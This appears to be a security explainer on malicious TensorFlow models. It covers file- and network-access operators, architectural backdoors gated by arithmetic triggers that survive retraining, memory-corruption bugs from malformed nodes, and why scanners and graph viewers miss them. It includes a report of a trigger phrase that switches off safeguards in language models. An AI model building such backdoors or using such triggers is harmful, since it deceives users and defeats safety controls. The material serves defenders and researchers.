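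The results for the two sharing sites are harder to interpret. Hugging Face's built-in scanning uses PickleScan, which concentrates on pickle files and so is unlikely to find a harmful TensorFlow graph. TensorFlow Hub may have missed the attacks because it did not scan for malware at all. Kaggle, which now hosts its models, has not publicly documented any such scanning.

Zhu and colleagues reported their findings to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, and wrote that they were working with all three to address the problems. There is little public evidence of a fix aimed at TensorAbuse since then. In October 2025, Hugging Face announced that it would add VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. This would broaden its scanning, but antivirus programs that look for known malware may not recognise a harmful arrangement of ordinary TensorFlow operators.

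Protect AI and Palo Alto Networks both warn about SavedModels that can access files, but the examples in their published descriptions, ReadFile and WriteFile, are the easy cases. In September 2025, four months after the symposium, Nabeel and Starov still wrote that the scanners on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub could not detect some of the stealthier attacks.

### Why an operator's name is weak evidence

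Programmers name an operator after its main purpose, but its kernel may also be able to do other things. The debugging operator can send values to another computer, which helps developers but also lets an attacker send stolen data. An operator that loads training records may read any file as a series of bytes, because it cannot check whether those bytes are training data. Nabeel and Starov call such abilities hidden when they are not the operator's primary or obvious purpose.

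An inspector who judges a model by its operators' names can therefore pass a malicious model because its operators seem to deal only with datasets, printing or debugging, or reject a harmless one because it contains ReadFile. Adding more operators to a denylist reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. Ali and Case consider it impractical to block such legitimate functions altogether, since harmless models and standard workflows depend on them.

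It is better to check what each operator receives. JFrog advises users to examine the paths passed to ReadFile and WriteFile before judging a model. Zhu and colleagues propose a similar defence for a wider range of operators, using a scanner that finds exploitable operators in the graph and inspects their inputs and settings, such as file paths and network addresses. A fixed path to someone's private keys would be very hard to explain innocently, while a path to the model's own word list is normal.

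This works only if the inspector can determine the value. `saved_model.pb` doesn't always contain the path, because a caller may supply it with a prediction request or the graph may read it from a variable in the checkpoint. Inspecting the checkpoint can reveal stored values, but not those that the graph calculates or receives while it runs. An inspector who can't determine a path should report it as unresolved rather than assume the model is safe.

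The model's purpose also helps in judging whether an operator is suspicious. A finished image classifier has little reason to send intermediate values to another computer, though a developer may have had a good reason to do so during training. Such an operator in a published model may be a harmless leftover, but the publisher should be able to explain it. Someone who doesn't get a convincing explanation can use another model or run this one in isolation.

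### Whether this is a flaw in TensorFlow

Under TensorFlow's security policy, these attacks do not exploit a vulnerability, because they work only if someone runs an untrusted model. In an older edition of the policy, TensorFlow's developers explained that letting graphs access files and the network "makes for a powerful machine learning platform, but it has security implications".

Good arguments support this position. If Google removed the operators that reach files and the network, it would break a lot of legitimate software. If it changed only the 20 APIs that Zhu and colleagues exploited, attackers could look for others among the remaining persistent APIs.

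A partial restriction could also make users too confident. Keras's safe mode is meant to block dangerous ways of loading a model, but Digregorio and colleagues describe a vulnerability from early 2025, CVE-2025-1550, that let attackers run code while a model loaded even with safe mode on. If users follow Google's simpler rule and treat every untrusted model as untrusted code, they at least don't rely on a protection that may fail.

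However, the argument from intended behaviour is stronger in some cases than in others. Google clearly intended WriteFile to write files, and anyone who reads its name can expect it to. The claim that users accept the risk of a debugging operator sending their data to a stranger is less convincing, because most people who download an image classifier don't know such an operator exists. The design also comes from a setting in which the people who wrote a graph often ran it themselves, whereas on a public sharing site the author and the user may be strangers.

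Because Google doesn't regard this behaviour as a vulnerability, there is no reason to expect a security advisory or a corrected version. Companies usually rely on these to learn about security problems and fix them, so a company can keep TensorFlow fully up to date and remain exposed.

Google is right that TensorAbuse isn't an ordinary bug, and no small correction to TensorFlow would remove it. But TensorFlow's loader could make the risk easier to see, for example by listing a model's file and network operators and asking for permission before running them. The list of such operators would need regular maintenance, and users might approve everything without reading. They would still have more information than they do now, when the load function accepts a model with network operators in the same way as one that only multiplies by five.

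## Hidden triggers built from ordinary arithmetic nodes

An attacker can falsify a model's answers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, without operators that reach files or the network. The attacker adds nodes that check each input for a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture, and replace the model's answer when the trigger is present. Researchers call this an architectural backdoor because it is in the graph's structure, not the learned weights.

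### The gating formula

Suppose f(x) is the honest model's answer to an input x. The attacker adds a detector g(x), which returns 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and a fixed answer t. The altered model returns:

y = (1 − g(x)) f(x) + g(x) t

Take an image classifier with the labels cat, dog and bird. It gives a photo of a dog the scores f(x) = (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), and the attacker wants the answer "cat", so t = (1, 0, 0). If the photo doesn't contain the trigger, g(x) is 0:

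y = 1 × (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) + 0 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.1, 0.7, 0.2)

If someone adds the trigger to the photo, g(x) is 1. Assuming that the mark is too small to change the honest model's scores, the result is:

y = 0 × (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) + 1 × (1, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0)

The model now answers "cat" with complete confidence.

Apart from the detector, this takes a subtraction node, two multiplication nodes, an addition node and a few constants. They run on every prediction, since the model always calculates both answers and multiplies one by zero. TensorFlow doesn't skip these nodes, because the output depends on them, and Grappler can't calculate them in advance, because g depends on the input. TensorFlow graphs can also contain real branches, and some of the backdoors described below use them to choose between the two answers.

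Users normally test a model on pictures without the trigger. For these pictures y equals f(x) exactly, so the altered model has the same accuracy as the original. A test reveals the backdoor only if a test picture contains the trigger.

A real detector may not return exactly 0 for a clean photo. If g returns 0.1, the scores become (0.19, 0.63, 0.18) and "dog" still wins. In this example, "cat" overtakes "dog" only when g exceeds 0.375, so a weak false signal doesn't change the label. A detector that wrongly returns 1 for 2% of clean pictures can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points.

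### Why retraining can leave the backdoor in place

People who download a model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Training works out how a small change in each weight w would affect the output, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the altered model, that effect is:

∂y/∂w = (1 − g(x)) ∂f/∂w

On a clean picture, g is 0, so the weights change as they would in a model without the backdoor. On a picture with the trigger, g is 1 and the weights have no effect on the output, so the model learns nothing from the picture, even if the user has labeled it correctly. If g consists of fixed operations and constants, it has no weights for training to adjust. The backdoor survives even if the user discards every weight and retrains from random values, because the formula holds for any f.

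Retraining a SavedModel changes only the values in its checkpoint, so the constants in such a backdoor stay unchanged in the graph. A copy of MobileNet with this backdoor would still have 83 trainable variables.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*. They trained image classifiers with and without backdoors from the same random starting point and turned off all other sources of randomness. The trained weights were identical to the last bit. Their proof that a backdoor can survive any amount of retraining uses a version of the formula in which t is zero, so a triggered model returns a row of zeros.

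### The first test of retraining from scratch

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of an architectural backdoor that survives retraining. In its threat model, an attacker publishes the code for a model's architecture, which other people then copy and train on their own data. This is plausible because many slightly different versions of well-known architectures circulate online, and few users check them against the original.

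The trigger is a checkerboard of three by three pixels in the bottom left corner of the image. An earlier version used a plain white square, but ordinary white areas could set off the detector. The new detector uses fixed functions that respond strongly only where black and white pixels are close together.

The design's one difference from the gating formula is that it adds a large number to values in the middle of the network instead of replacing the final answer. This garbles the rest of the calculation, so the attacker can make the model fail but can't choose which wrong answer it gives.

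Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this architectural backdoor with two older kinds stored in the weights. BadNets poisons the training data so the model learns to react to a trigger, and "handcrafted" backdoors are made by editing the weights directly. All three worked when the victim used the model unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the best of 50 models with the architectural backdoor labelled 80.2% of clean pictures correctly, against 81.4% for a normal model. With the trigger, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing.

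The researchers then fine-tuned models for German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually, but the architectural one kept working.

For the hardest test, the researchers discarded all the weights of models trained on CIFAR-10 and trained the same architectures to recognise 12 celebrities in the IMDB-Wiki collection of faces. Both older backdoors vanished because the weights that held them were gone. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing whenever the trigger was present. One retrained model identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith. The paper describes the drop in accuracy as eightfold in one place and tenfold in another. The researchers trained each kind of model 50 times, so the drop wasn't the result of one lucky run.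 The backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and on the German signs, but it lowered the face model's accuracy on clean pictures.

In the version of their paper published in 2023, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a backdoor that lets the attacker choose which class the model outputs. It succeeded every time after retraining from scratch, whichever class they picked. This backdoor needs an unusual output layer, which they thought would be much easier for a person to spot.

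### Triggers of any shape

The checkerboard design had other weaknesses. Langford and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, report that it worked only some of the time, that training could disable it, and that nobody had explained how to adapt it to other patterns.

Langford and colleagues solved these problems by building the detector from logic gates, the yes-or-no operations that computer chips use. Combinations of gates can recognise any pattern, and ordinary arithmetic can imitate the gates without trainable weights. The researchers found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic gate from four operations, so a defender can't rely on searching graphs for one characteristic group of nodes.

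They sorted architectural backdoors into twelve types by asking three questions:

- Does the detector use constants that the attacker has stored in the graph, or only operators?
- Does its signal travel to the output on a separate path, through the model's normal layers, or on a path that leaves and rejoins those layers several times?
- Does the attacker choose the wrong answer or just spoil the right one?

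All twelve types worked every time in tests on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Half slowed the model by 5.4% or less, which few users would notice. But one type, which sends a targeted signal through the normal layers, made the model more than a hundred times slower.

An attacker can also add such a backdoor to a finished model without training anything. In a paper presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, Langford and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, to an accuracy of 92.96% and loaded its weights into altered architectures. Exact detectors did not reduce accuracy, and the worst imprecise detector lowered it by 2.2 percentage points.

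### When retraining or restructuring disturbs the backdoor

Retraining can damage a detector that has its own weights. The detector may stop recognising its trigger if the user trains those weights along with the rest of the model, and almost certainly will if the user resets them to random values.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that their backdoors consistently failed when the detector read values from the middle of the network instead of the original picture. Retraining changes what those values mean, even on the same data, so a fixed detector no longer finds the pattern it was built to detect.

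A third weakness is a detector that often reacts to clean pictures. If layers with trainable weights come after the point where the false signal enters the network, training can adjust them to cancel it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this happen with some of their designs. They also ran an automated search for backdoored architectures, and a few passes of fine-tuning removed nearly all of the backdoors it found. The only backdoors that remained had triggers that no normal picture could contain, such as negative pixel values. Training can't cancel the gating formula this way if the gate is the last step and g is exactly 1, because the model's weights then don't affect the output.

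Users also change a model's structure, often for reasons unrelated to security. Someone who adapts a classifier to new labels usually removes its last layers and trains replacements. If the gate is in those layers, removing them also removes the backdoor. A gate earlier in the model would remain, but the new layers might respond differently to its signal, so the attacker could lose control over the model's answer. Changing how the program scales pixel values before passing them to the model could also disable a detector that matches exact colours.

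The most thorough change is to load the downloaded weights into an architecture built from trusted source code. This removes any backdoor that has no weights, and the model should stay just as accurate. It doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights themselves.

### ShadowLogic

In *ShadowLogic* (October 2024), Wickens, Schulz and Bonner of HiddenLayer described a technique for adding trigger logic to finished models. They presented it as new, although it has much in common with the academic work.

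The first target was a ResNet image classifier. When a red square was added to the top left corner of 11 pictures, the altered model identified every one as a tench, a kind of fish. It labelled the same pictures correctly without the square, and the original model labelled them correctly with or without it.

The next backdoor used the model's own prediction as its trigger instead of a mark on the picture. It changed every answer of "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian". A test set with enough German shepherds would expose this backdoor, because it acted on clean pictures too.

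They also altered YOLO, a model that finds objects in video, so that it stopped reporting a person when it also detected a cup in the scene. An attacker could activate the backdoor by carrying a cup past a security camera, without touching the video file. The researchers report no loss of performance but give no measurements.

Wickens and colleagues claimed that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but they didn't include a test. HiddenLayer published one ten months later in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). Ring and Divyanshu put a ShadowLogic backdoor in a small network that decides whether a picture contains a person. A red square in the corner of the picture made the network answer "no person". For comparison, they trained a second copy on mislabelled pictures to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in its weights. They then fine-tuned both models on clean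 data.

| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| With ShadowLogic | 76.77% | 100% |
| With ShadowLogic, after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| With backdoor in the weights | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| With backdoor in the weights, after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original model has a trigger success rate of 36% without any backdoor, probably because it fails to detect many people even when the trigger is absent. Ring and Divyanshu write that fine-tuning more than halved the success rate of the backdoor in the weights. Measured against the original model's 36%, fine-tuning seems to have removed the backdoor's effect entirely.

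The ShadowLogic result matches the formula's prediction because the detector only compares pixels with fixed values. The result comes from one small network and a short training run, and the researchers didn't retrain the model from scratch.

They also converted the backdoored model from PyTorch to ONNX and then to NVIDIA's TensorRT format, and the backdoor worked after both conversions. This is also unsurprising, because a correct converter preserves the original model's answers, including the wrong ones. Conversion could still break a backdoor if the new format lacks an operator the backdoor uses or rounds numbers too coarsely for the detector. Langford and colleagues note, for example, that the original checkerboard design relied on operations that ONNX didn't support.

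Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. Wickens and colleagues made Microsoft's Phi-3 respond to a trigger phrase with a sentence they had chosen. In a 2025 conference paper also titled *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring used a trigger phrase to switch off the safeguards of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, and succeeded with more than 60% of harmful requests. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that let one user read or change the answers to other users' requests processed in the same batch.

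### DeepPayload and the evidence from TensorFlow

Wickens and colleagues say their attack works in any format that stores a graph, and they name TensorFlow as an example, but all their experiments used ONNX. The best evidence from TensorFlow itself is an older paper, *DeepPayload* (2021), in which Li, Hua and colleagues altered models in TensorFlow's graph format and in LiteRT's, a year before Bober-Irizar and colleagues coined the term "architectural backdoor".

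The attack used the gating formula, with a small neural network as the detector. The detector had to recognise real objects in front of a phone's camera at any distance and angle, which a simple pixel comparison can't do. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, since a few photos of the trigger and a public image collection are enough to train the detector.

To test the detector, Li and colleagues asked 30 people to take 12 photos each, most of them with a trigger object in view. The detector worked best on a warning icon on a phone screen, which it found in 89.3% of the photos that contained it, compared with 73.2% for a face mask and 58.1% for a handwritten letter T. The 93.5% success rate in the paper's abstract is the detector's accuracy across photos with and without the icon.

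The researchers also measured the side effects on five well-known image classifiers. The backdoor delayed each prediction by less than two milliseconds. It lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because the detector sometimes reacted to clean pictures.

They then searched 43,507 Android apps and found 116 that contained a TensorFlow or LiteRT model. They tried to automatically extract each model, add the backdoor and put the model back. Afterwards, 54 of the apps (46.6%) still ran normally, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads, though the researchers did not necessarily trigger the backdoor in all 54. In the three examples they describe in detail, a traffic-sign app read a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping", a face-recognition app mistook one person for another, and an app for visually impaired people read a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

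Of the 62 failures, 34 came from protection against repackaging, such as a check that the app still has its developer's signature. The rest were mostly technical problems that an attacker could solve with more work, such as an unfamiliar file format or a model that processes sound. Li and colleagues recommend that apps check the model file's signature each time they run. They reported the problem to the developers of the apps they had altered. The apps date from about 2020, and the share of vulnerable apps may be quite different now.

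DeepPayload shows that the gate works in TensorFlow's formats, but Li and colleagues didn't retrain the altered models. Their detector has trained weights, so it might not survive retraining. None of these studies reports retraining a SavedModel with a weight-free backdoor. The claim that such a backdoor would survive is based on the mathematics and on tests in other frameworks. The argument is strong because TensorFlow calculates the effect of each weight by the same rules as those frameworks.

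Palo Alto Networks' *Architectural Backdoors* describes a scanner warning specifically for SavedModel files but contains no example or test. It says the backdoor is typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. This description fits DeepPayload and ShadowLogic's red-square backdoor, but not the types of backdoor that send their signal through the model's normal layers.

At least three separate groups have provided evidence for the general method: Li's team, the university researchers around Bober-Irizar and Langford, and HiddenLayer. The specific figures for ShadowLogic are less well supported. They come from HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for such backdoors, and the later paper on language models isn't an independent check because Schulz and Ring also wrote HiddenLayer's earlier reports.

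### Where attackers can add the branch, and how to remove it

The review *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) also lists twelve types of backdoor, but groups them mainly by how the attacker gets the branch into the model. An attacker can write it into the architecture, as Bober-Irizar and colleagues did. A compromised compiler or converter can insert it while translating a clean model into another format. A manipulated program for automatic architecture design can favour designs that contain it. An attacker may also combine these methods, so that one part survives if a defender finds another.

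A backdoor inserted through a converter is the hardest for a careful developer to notice, because the Python code and the training data can both be clean and the branch appears only in the exported graph. The developer therefore has to examine the file that goes to users as well as the source code, ideally by comparing that file with a trusted graph.

Childress and colleagues contradict themselves on whether attackers already use these backdoors. They write of "confirmed examples" in public collections of models, but elsewhere they call the same scanner findings suspicious, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the hidden branches. The second description fits the evidence better. They also cite 352,000 findings by the Guardian scanner in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but these cover every kind of unsafe or suspicious content, and the survey gives no separate count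 of architectural backdoors.

Many established defences don't work here because they look for the backdoor in the weights. Pruning, for example, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, but a fixed branch may contain no neurons. Another method finds the trigger and trains the model to give the right answer despite it. This fails with the gating formula because the model can't learn from pictures that contain the trigger.

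Formal verification can in principle either prove that no small change to a given picture will alter the model's answer or find a change that does. Childress and colleagues consider it too slow for large models. The proof also covers only pictures close to the one the defender chose, so it may not rule out a larger trigger.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output, and looking for parts of the graph whose output always stays within fixed limits. Both checks suit simple designs like theirs but are less useful for architectures designed by a search program, which are so irregular that one more connection hardly stands out.

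Once a defender has found the branch, they should remove it from the graph. Childress and colleagues advise testing the model again, both on clean pictures and on pictures with the trigger. If the trigger still works some of the time, the model probably contains more branches. Removal is easy when the backdoor has a separate path, but it can damage the model when the attacker has built the signal into layers that the model also uses for its normal task. The defender should then export the repaired model with trusted tools, because a compromised converter would add the branch again.

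## Malformed nodes and memory errors

The backdoors described so far are valid graphs that TensorFlow executes correctly. An attacker can also add a malformed node to a model, which the file format can store but TensorFlow's code isn't written to handle. The node may lack a required field, contain the wrong type of data, declare an impossible shape or refer to a table entry that doesn't exist. A function that calls itself is a similar fault.

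Protocol Buffers only checks that the file follows its encoding, so TensorFlow has to check whether the nodes are valid. If the node y in the graph for y = 5x listed an input called "seven", TensorFlow would find no node with that name and reject the graph with an error. The program loading the graph could then continue without the model.

Google wrote most of TensorFlow's runtime in C++, which doesn't automatically stop a program from reading or writing past the end of an array. When the code doesn't check for this, the process may crash, read memory that belongs to other data, or overwrite that memory.

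### From parsing to execution

After parsing `saved_model.pb`, the loader looks up the entries it needs, such as the signature that marks the model's initialisation operation. *PYSEC-2026-3135*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that older versions assumed this signature always contained the expected output. If an attacker removed that output from the file, the loader tried to use an invalid memory address and the process crashed.

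TensorFlow then adds the nodes to a graph in memory and works out their types. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3225* (2026) describes a crash at this stage. An altered node could make this type calculation return an error, which TensorFlow used as if it were a valid result.

Shapes can cause similar trouble. A shape of ten billion by ten billion has more elements than TensorFlow can count, and a partial shape leaves some dimensions unspecified. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a bug (CVE-2022-23582) in which either kind of shape triggered an assertion, a check that ends the process when a condition is false. An assertion prevents the program from continuing with bad data, but it also stops every other model in the same process, whereas an ordinary error would reject only the faulty model.

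Shape functions, which check the shapes of an operator's tensors, can themselves read memory outside their buffers. TensorFlow's list of advisories includes such a bug in an operator that reverses sequences. In eager mode, which executes operations one at a time and is intended for development, TensorFlow skips shape functions, so a kernel can't rely on their checks. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* records a crash in a list operator. TensorFlow's developers fixed the crash in 2022 and then had to fix it again for eager mode.

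Grappler, which optimises the graph before it first runs, has had the same kinds of bug, so a malformed node can do damage before the model makes a prediction. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3181*, an altered model could make Grappler build an array of a forbidden type, which triggered an assertion. TensorFlow's list also includes two bugs in which Grappler wrote outside the memory reserved for its data.

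Integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space set aside for it, is a common cause of memory errors during execution. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 65,536 × 65,536 gives zero. If a kernel calculates the size of a table this way, it may reserve far too little memory and then write past the end. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3146* describes a LiteRT operator that multiplied sizes from the model without checking for overflow, which in some cases let it read or write outside its arrays.

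### Four bugs that TensorFlow's developers fixed

*CVE-2020-15206*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how changing required names inside a SavedModel could crash the process that loads it or corrupt that process's data, and so take down a prediction server. TensorFlow's developers made two changes to fix this, but a user then reported another way to cause a failure. A further change completed the fix in version 2.3.1 and in updates to four older versions.

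The same releases fixed a bug in LiteRT, CVE-2020-15211. LiteRT keeps a model's arrays in a numbered table, and each operator lists its inputs and outputs by number. Some inputs are optional, and −1 means that the model omits one. As OSV's *GHSA-cvpc-8phh-8f45* (2020) explains, LiteRT's loading check accepted −1 for every operator, even for required inputs and outputs. The kernel then treated −1 as a real position and used the memory just before the start of the table.

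This let an attacker read and write memory outside the table, but only at a fixed distance from it, so TensorFlow's developers called the attacker's options "very limited in scope". They fixed the bug in six code changes. App developers could also write their own check that only permitted operators use −1, but TensorFlow's developers warned that this was error-prone and recommended upgrading.

The third case, CVE-2022-23591, involves a function that calls itself. TensorFlow's graph format forbids this, but the loader did not enforce the rule. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-23591*, resolving the function's nodes meant resolving the function again, and this repeated until TensorFlow ran out of stack, the memory that tracks a program's unfinished calls. The process then crashed. TensorFlow's developers fixed the bug in version 2.8.0 and in updates to three older versions. LiteRT had a similar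 problem a year earlier. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29591*, an attacker could set up a loop operator so that two parts of the model kept calling each other.

CVE-2022-23594 affected the code that converts TensorFlow graphs for MLIR, a system for building compilers. The code relied on several unchecked assumptions about the graph, so an altered SavedModel could crash Python and, in some cases, make the converter read or write outside its memory (NVD, *CVE-2022-23594*). The developers found these faults by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see which make it fail.

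The repair took several code changes, which Ecosyste.ms' *Out of bounds read in Tensorflow* lists for versions 2.8.0 and 2.7.1. The developers warned that more weaknesses might exist, and TensorFlow's list contains four more MLIR bugs from later in 2022, all of which caused crashes.

### From a crash to control

Most of these bugs can only stop the process. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to take a prediction service offline or end a monitored run early, but it doesn't let them steal a file or change a prediction. For example, OSV's *CVE-2022-23591* (2022) gives the bug involving a function that calls itself a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, based entirely on its effect on availability.

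Reading out-of-bounds memory can reveal secrets if the attacker can also extract them. Overwriting that memory is more dangerous because it may change what the program does next. OSV's *CVE-2022-23561* (2022) describes a LiteRT bug that could let an attacker overwrite a list the program uses to manage its memory. Under certain conditions, the attacker could then write to any address they chose.

The attacker would still have to find something useful to overwrite. Its position depends on the version of TensorFlow, the compiler and the operating system, and modern systems also place programs at random addresses to make such attacks harder. An attack that works on one version may crash another. With WriteFile, by comparison, the attacker doesn't need to know the memory layout, and the same model works on many versions.

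Security databases disagree about how serious the memory error CVE-2022-23594 is. *CVE-2022-23594* (2022), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a medium score of 5.5, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-752* (2026) gives it 8.8. The higher score is based on the assumption that an attacker could read and change data as well as crash the program. That is possible in principle, but neither entry describes a working attack that does so.

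### Why an attacker seldom needs a memory bug

An attacker who can add a malformed node to a graph can usually add a valid one that reads or writes files. The attacks by Zhu and colleagues work this way. As Digregorio and colleagues describe, the code execution attack creates a Python file that loads instead of a widely used library when a program tries to import that library. The shell access attack adds a login key, as in JFrog's example, and sends the username to a remote server. Neither attack corrupts memory, so fixing every memory error in TensorFlow would not stop them.

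Tenable's recent advisory *CVE-2026-1462* describes a Keras layer that loaded an attacker's SavedModel even with safe mode on. The advisory says this lets the attacker execute arbitrary code with the victim's permissions when the model makes predictions. A SavedModel's ability to execute code counts as a vulnerability here, though not in TensorFlow, because Keras's safe mode is meant to prevent it.

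A memory bug is more useful to an attacker when valid operators can't do what the attacker wants. This may happen in a phone app whose runtime has no file operators, or on a service that rejects models containing them.

### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

TensorFlow's developers issued 200 numbered advisories in 2021 and 170 in 2022, but only 20 in 2023. *Google Tensorflow*, on the tracking site stack.watch, shows a similar fall, with one vulnerability in 2024, two in 2025 and none in 2026. However, *TensorFlow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* lists one from February 2026.

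That bug concerns where TensorFlow looks for a library on the machine, not malformed nodes. Debian's 2025 entry *CVE-2025-55559* describes a crash with an ordinary setting of a common image-processing layer, and Debian's developers class it as unimportant. Several OSV entries with 2026 numbers describe malformed models, but they are new listings of bugs that TensorFlow's developers fixed in 2022.

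TensorFlow's current rule for advisories excludes most memory errors that require an altered model, so fewer advisories don't necessarily mean fewer bugs. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) describes a tool that tests operators with unusual settings on graphics cards. The tool found 13 previously unknown bugs in TensorFlow, PyTorch and PaddlePaddle, a Chinese framework. Most were silent memory errors, which are easy to miss because the program keeps running.

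Other software that reads models has had similar problems recently:

- ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and small devices, had a memory overflow that could let an attacker run code while a model loaded. Averlon's *CVE-2025-54949* gives it a score of 9.8. Trail of Bits' *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (2026) lists at least 30 findings, including many integer overflows, an infinite loop and a model file that could make the program reserve unlimited memory.
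- Arm NN, a library for running models on Arm processors, could read beyond its memory when it optimised a crafted LiteRT file. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-42627*, the cause was an integer overflow in calculating an array's size, and the bug affects versions up to 27 March 2026.
- Even formats that developers consider safe have had such bugs. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) found six memory corruption vulnerabilities in code that reads model files. One example involves GGUF, a common format for language models.

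### TensorFlow's rule on memory errors

TensorFlow's security policy treats memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only if attackers can reach and exploit it "through production-grade, benign models". The model must be one that people might really use and must not be malicious, so the attack has to come from elsewhere, such as a picture that a stranger uploads. Anyone who reports memory corruption in a model must demonstrate an exploit against a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

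All four bugs above would probably fail this test, because each requires an altered model file. An integer overflow that GitLab lists from 2023 meets at least the first condition. A Full HD screen recording of 346 frames, about 12 seconds at 30 frames per second, could trigger it. Each frame has 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 values, so 346 frames have 2,152,396,800, just over the limit of a signed 32-bit integer. This is probably the bug that TensorFlow's list describes as a crash when opening an animated GIF, and the policy considers GIFs safe to accept from strangers. A reporter would still have to show that an attacker could do more than crash the program.

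The rule makes sense for ordinary use of TensorFlow. Someone who runs an untrusted graph has already given its author access to files and the network, so a memory error usually adds little further access. Fuzzing can also find more of these errors than developers have time to fix, and each advisory creates work for every company that uses TensorFlow. The rule lets developers concentrate on bugs that threaten people who use benign models. Advisories for malformed graphs could also suggest that a fully patched TensorFlow can run malicious models safely.

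The rule works less well for services that run their users' models. A service might permit only arithmetic operators to block access to files, but TensorFlow's list includes memory errors in those operators too. One affected `Dequantize`, which converts whole numbers back to decimals. If an attacker could turn such an error into code execution, restricting operators would no longer protect the service.

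A sandbox around the process would limit the damage, but native code can make system calls that no TensorFlow operator makes, so the attacker would have more ways to try to escape it. The risk is greater if several customers' models share a process. One customer's model might read another's data from memory, and even a crash would interrupt the service for everyone. TensorFlow's developers don't count such a crash as a vulnerability, and recommend measures such as rate limits and automatic restarts.

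Google's Chrome team treats memory errors in machine-learning code much more seriously. A March 2026 release fixed a memory overflow in WebML, the part of Chrome that runs models for web pages. The team rated the flaw critical, according to FreeBSD's copy of the release notes. An attacker could potentially exploit it through a crafted web page, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-3913*. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* lists preventing arbitrary code execution among the team's main goals.

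The two positions are consistent because the products offer different protections. People expect to visit an unknown web page without giving its author control of their computer, so a memory error in Chrome breaks an important protection. TensorFlow doesn't offer that protection for unknown models. Like Chrome, a service that accepts its users' models handles untrusted input, but it runs software maintained under TensorFlow's policy. It should therefore install TensorFlow updates even when they mention no vulnerability, and run each customer's models in their own isolated process. If a model repeatedly crashes its process, the service should stop restarting it and examine the file.

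## Why looking at a model or testing it misses the problem

Before using a downloaded model, someone can open its graph in a viewer and look for anything strange, or run it on test inputs and see whether it answers correctly. These checks find careless attacks, but a careful attacker can get past both.

### Reading the graph in a viewer

The graph for y = 5x fits in a table with three rows, but real models can have thousands of nodes. In *Hierarchical expansion of large graphs*, a thread on Netron's issue tracker, a user reported that the viewer never finished loading char-rnn, a small model that generates text one character at a time. Netron's developer replied that the graph had more than 5,000 nodes and that GraphViz, another drawing program, didn't finish either. The file came from TensorFlow 1.0 and probably included training nodes, which a model saved only for predictions can leave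 out.

Five added nodes would make up 0.1% of that graph. At ten seconds per node, an inspector would need about 14 hours to look at the whole graph.

The thread is old, but Netron's developers still list its TensorFlow support as experimental. Google Research's *Model Explorer* explains that large graphs are hard to view because the work of arranging the nodes grows dramatically with their number, and even a successful drawing tends to be too dense to interpret. Google therefore built a viewer that starts with the top layers and lets the user expand them one at a time. According to Google's product page, also titled *Model Explorer*, the viewer can display thousands of nodes without difficulty.

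Even with a faster viewer, the user has to decide which layer to expand. Viewers usually group the nodes of a TensorFlow graph by name, and whoever writes the file chooses the names, so an attacker can put the added nodes in a group that sounds like part of the model.

Nested functions make the search longer. According to TensorFlow's documentation, a call to a traced function typically becomes a single `PartitionedCall` node, although the exact operations are an internal detail. A drawing of the top-level graph therefore doesn't show a branch added three calls down.

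The names in a graph offer little help, because TensorFlow generates many of them itself. It may call a traced function `__inference_call_1873`, and it names repeated multiplications `Mul_1`, `Mul_2` and so on, which makes an extra `Mul_37` hard to notice.

Comparing the graph with the developer's Python code is also difficult because exporters and compilers rewrite graphs, as Grappler does. For example, TensorFlow's compiler documentation describes a step that gathers the operations assigned to one device and replaces them with a single launch operation. A graph without a backdoor can therefore contain nodes that nobody wrote, and an inspector who treats each one as suspicious will get many false alarms.

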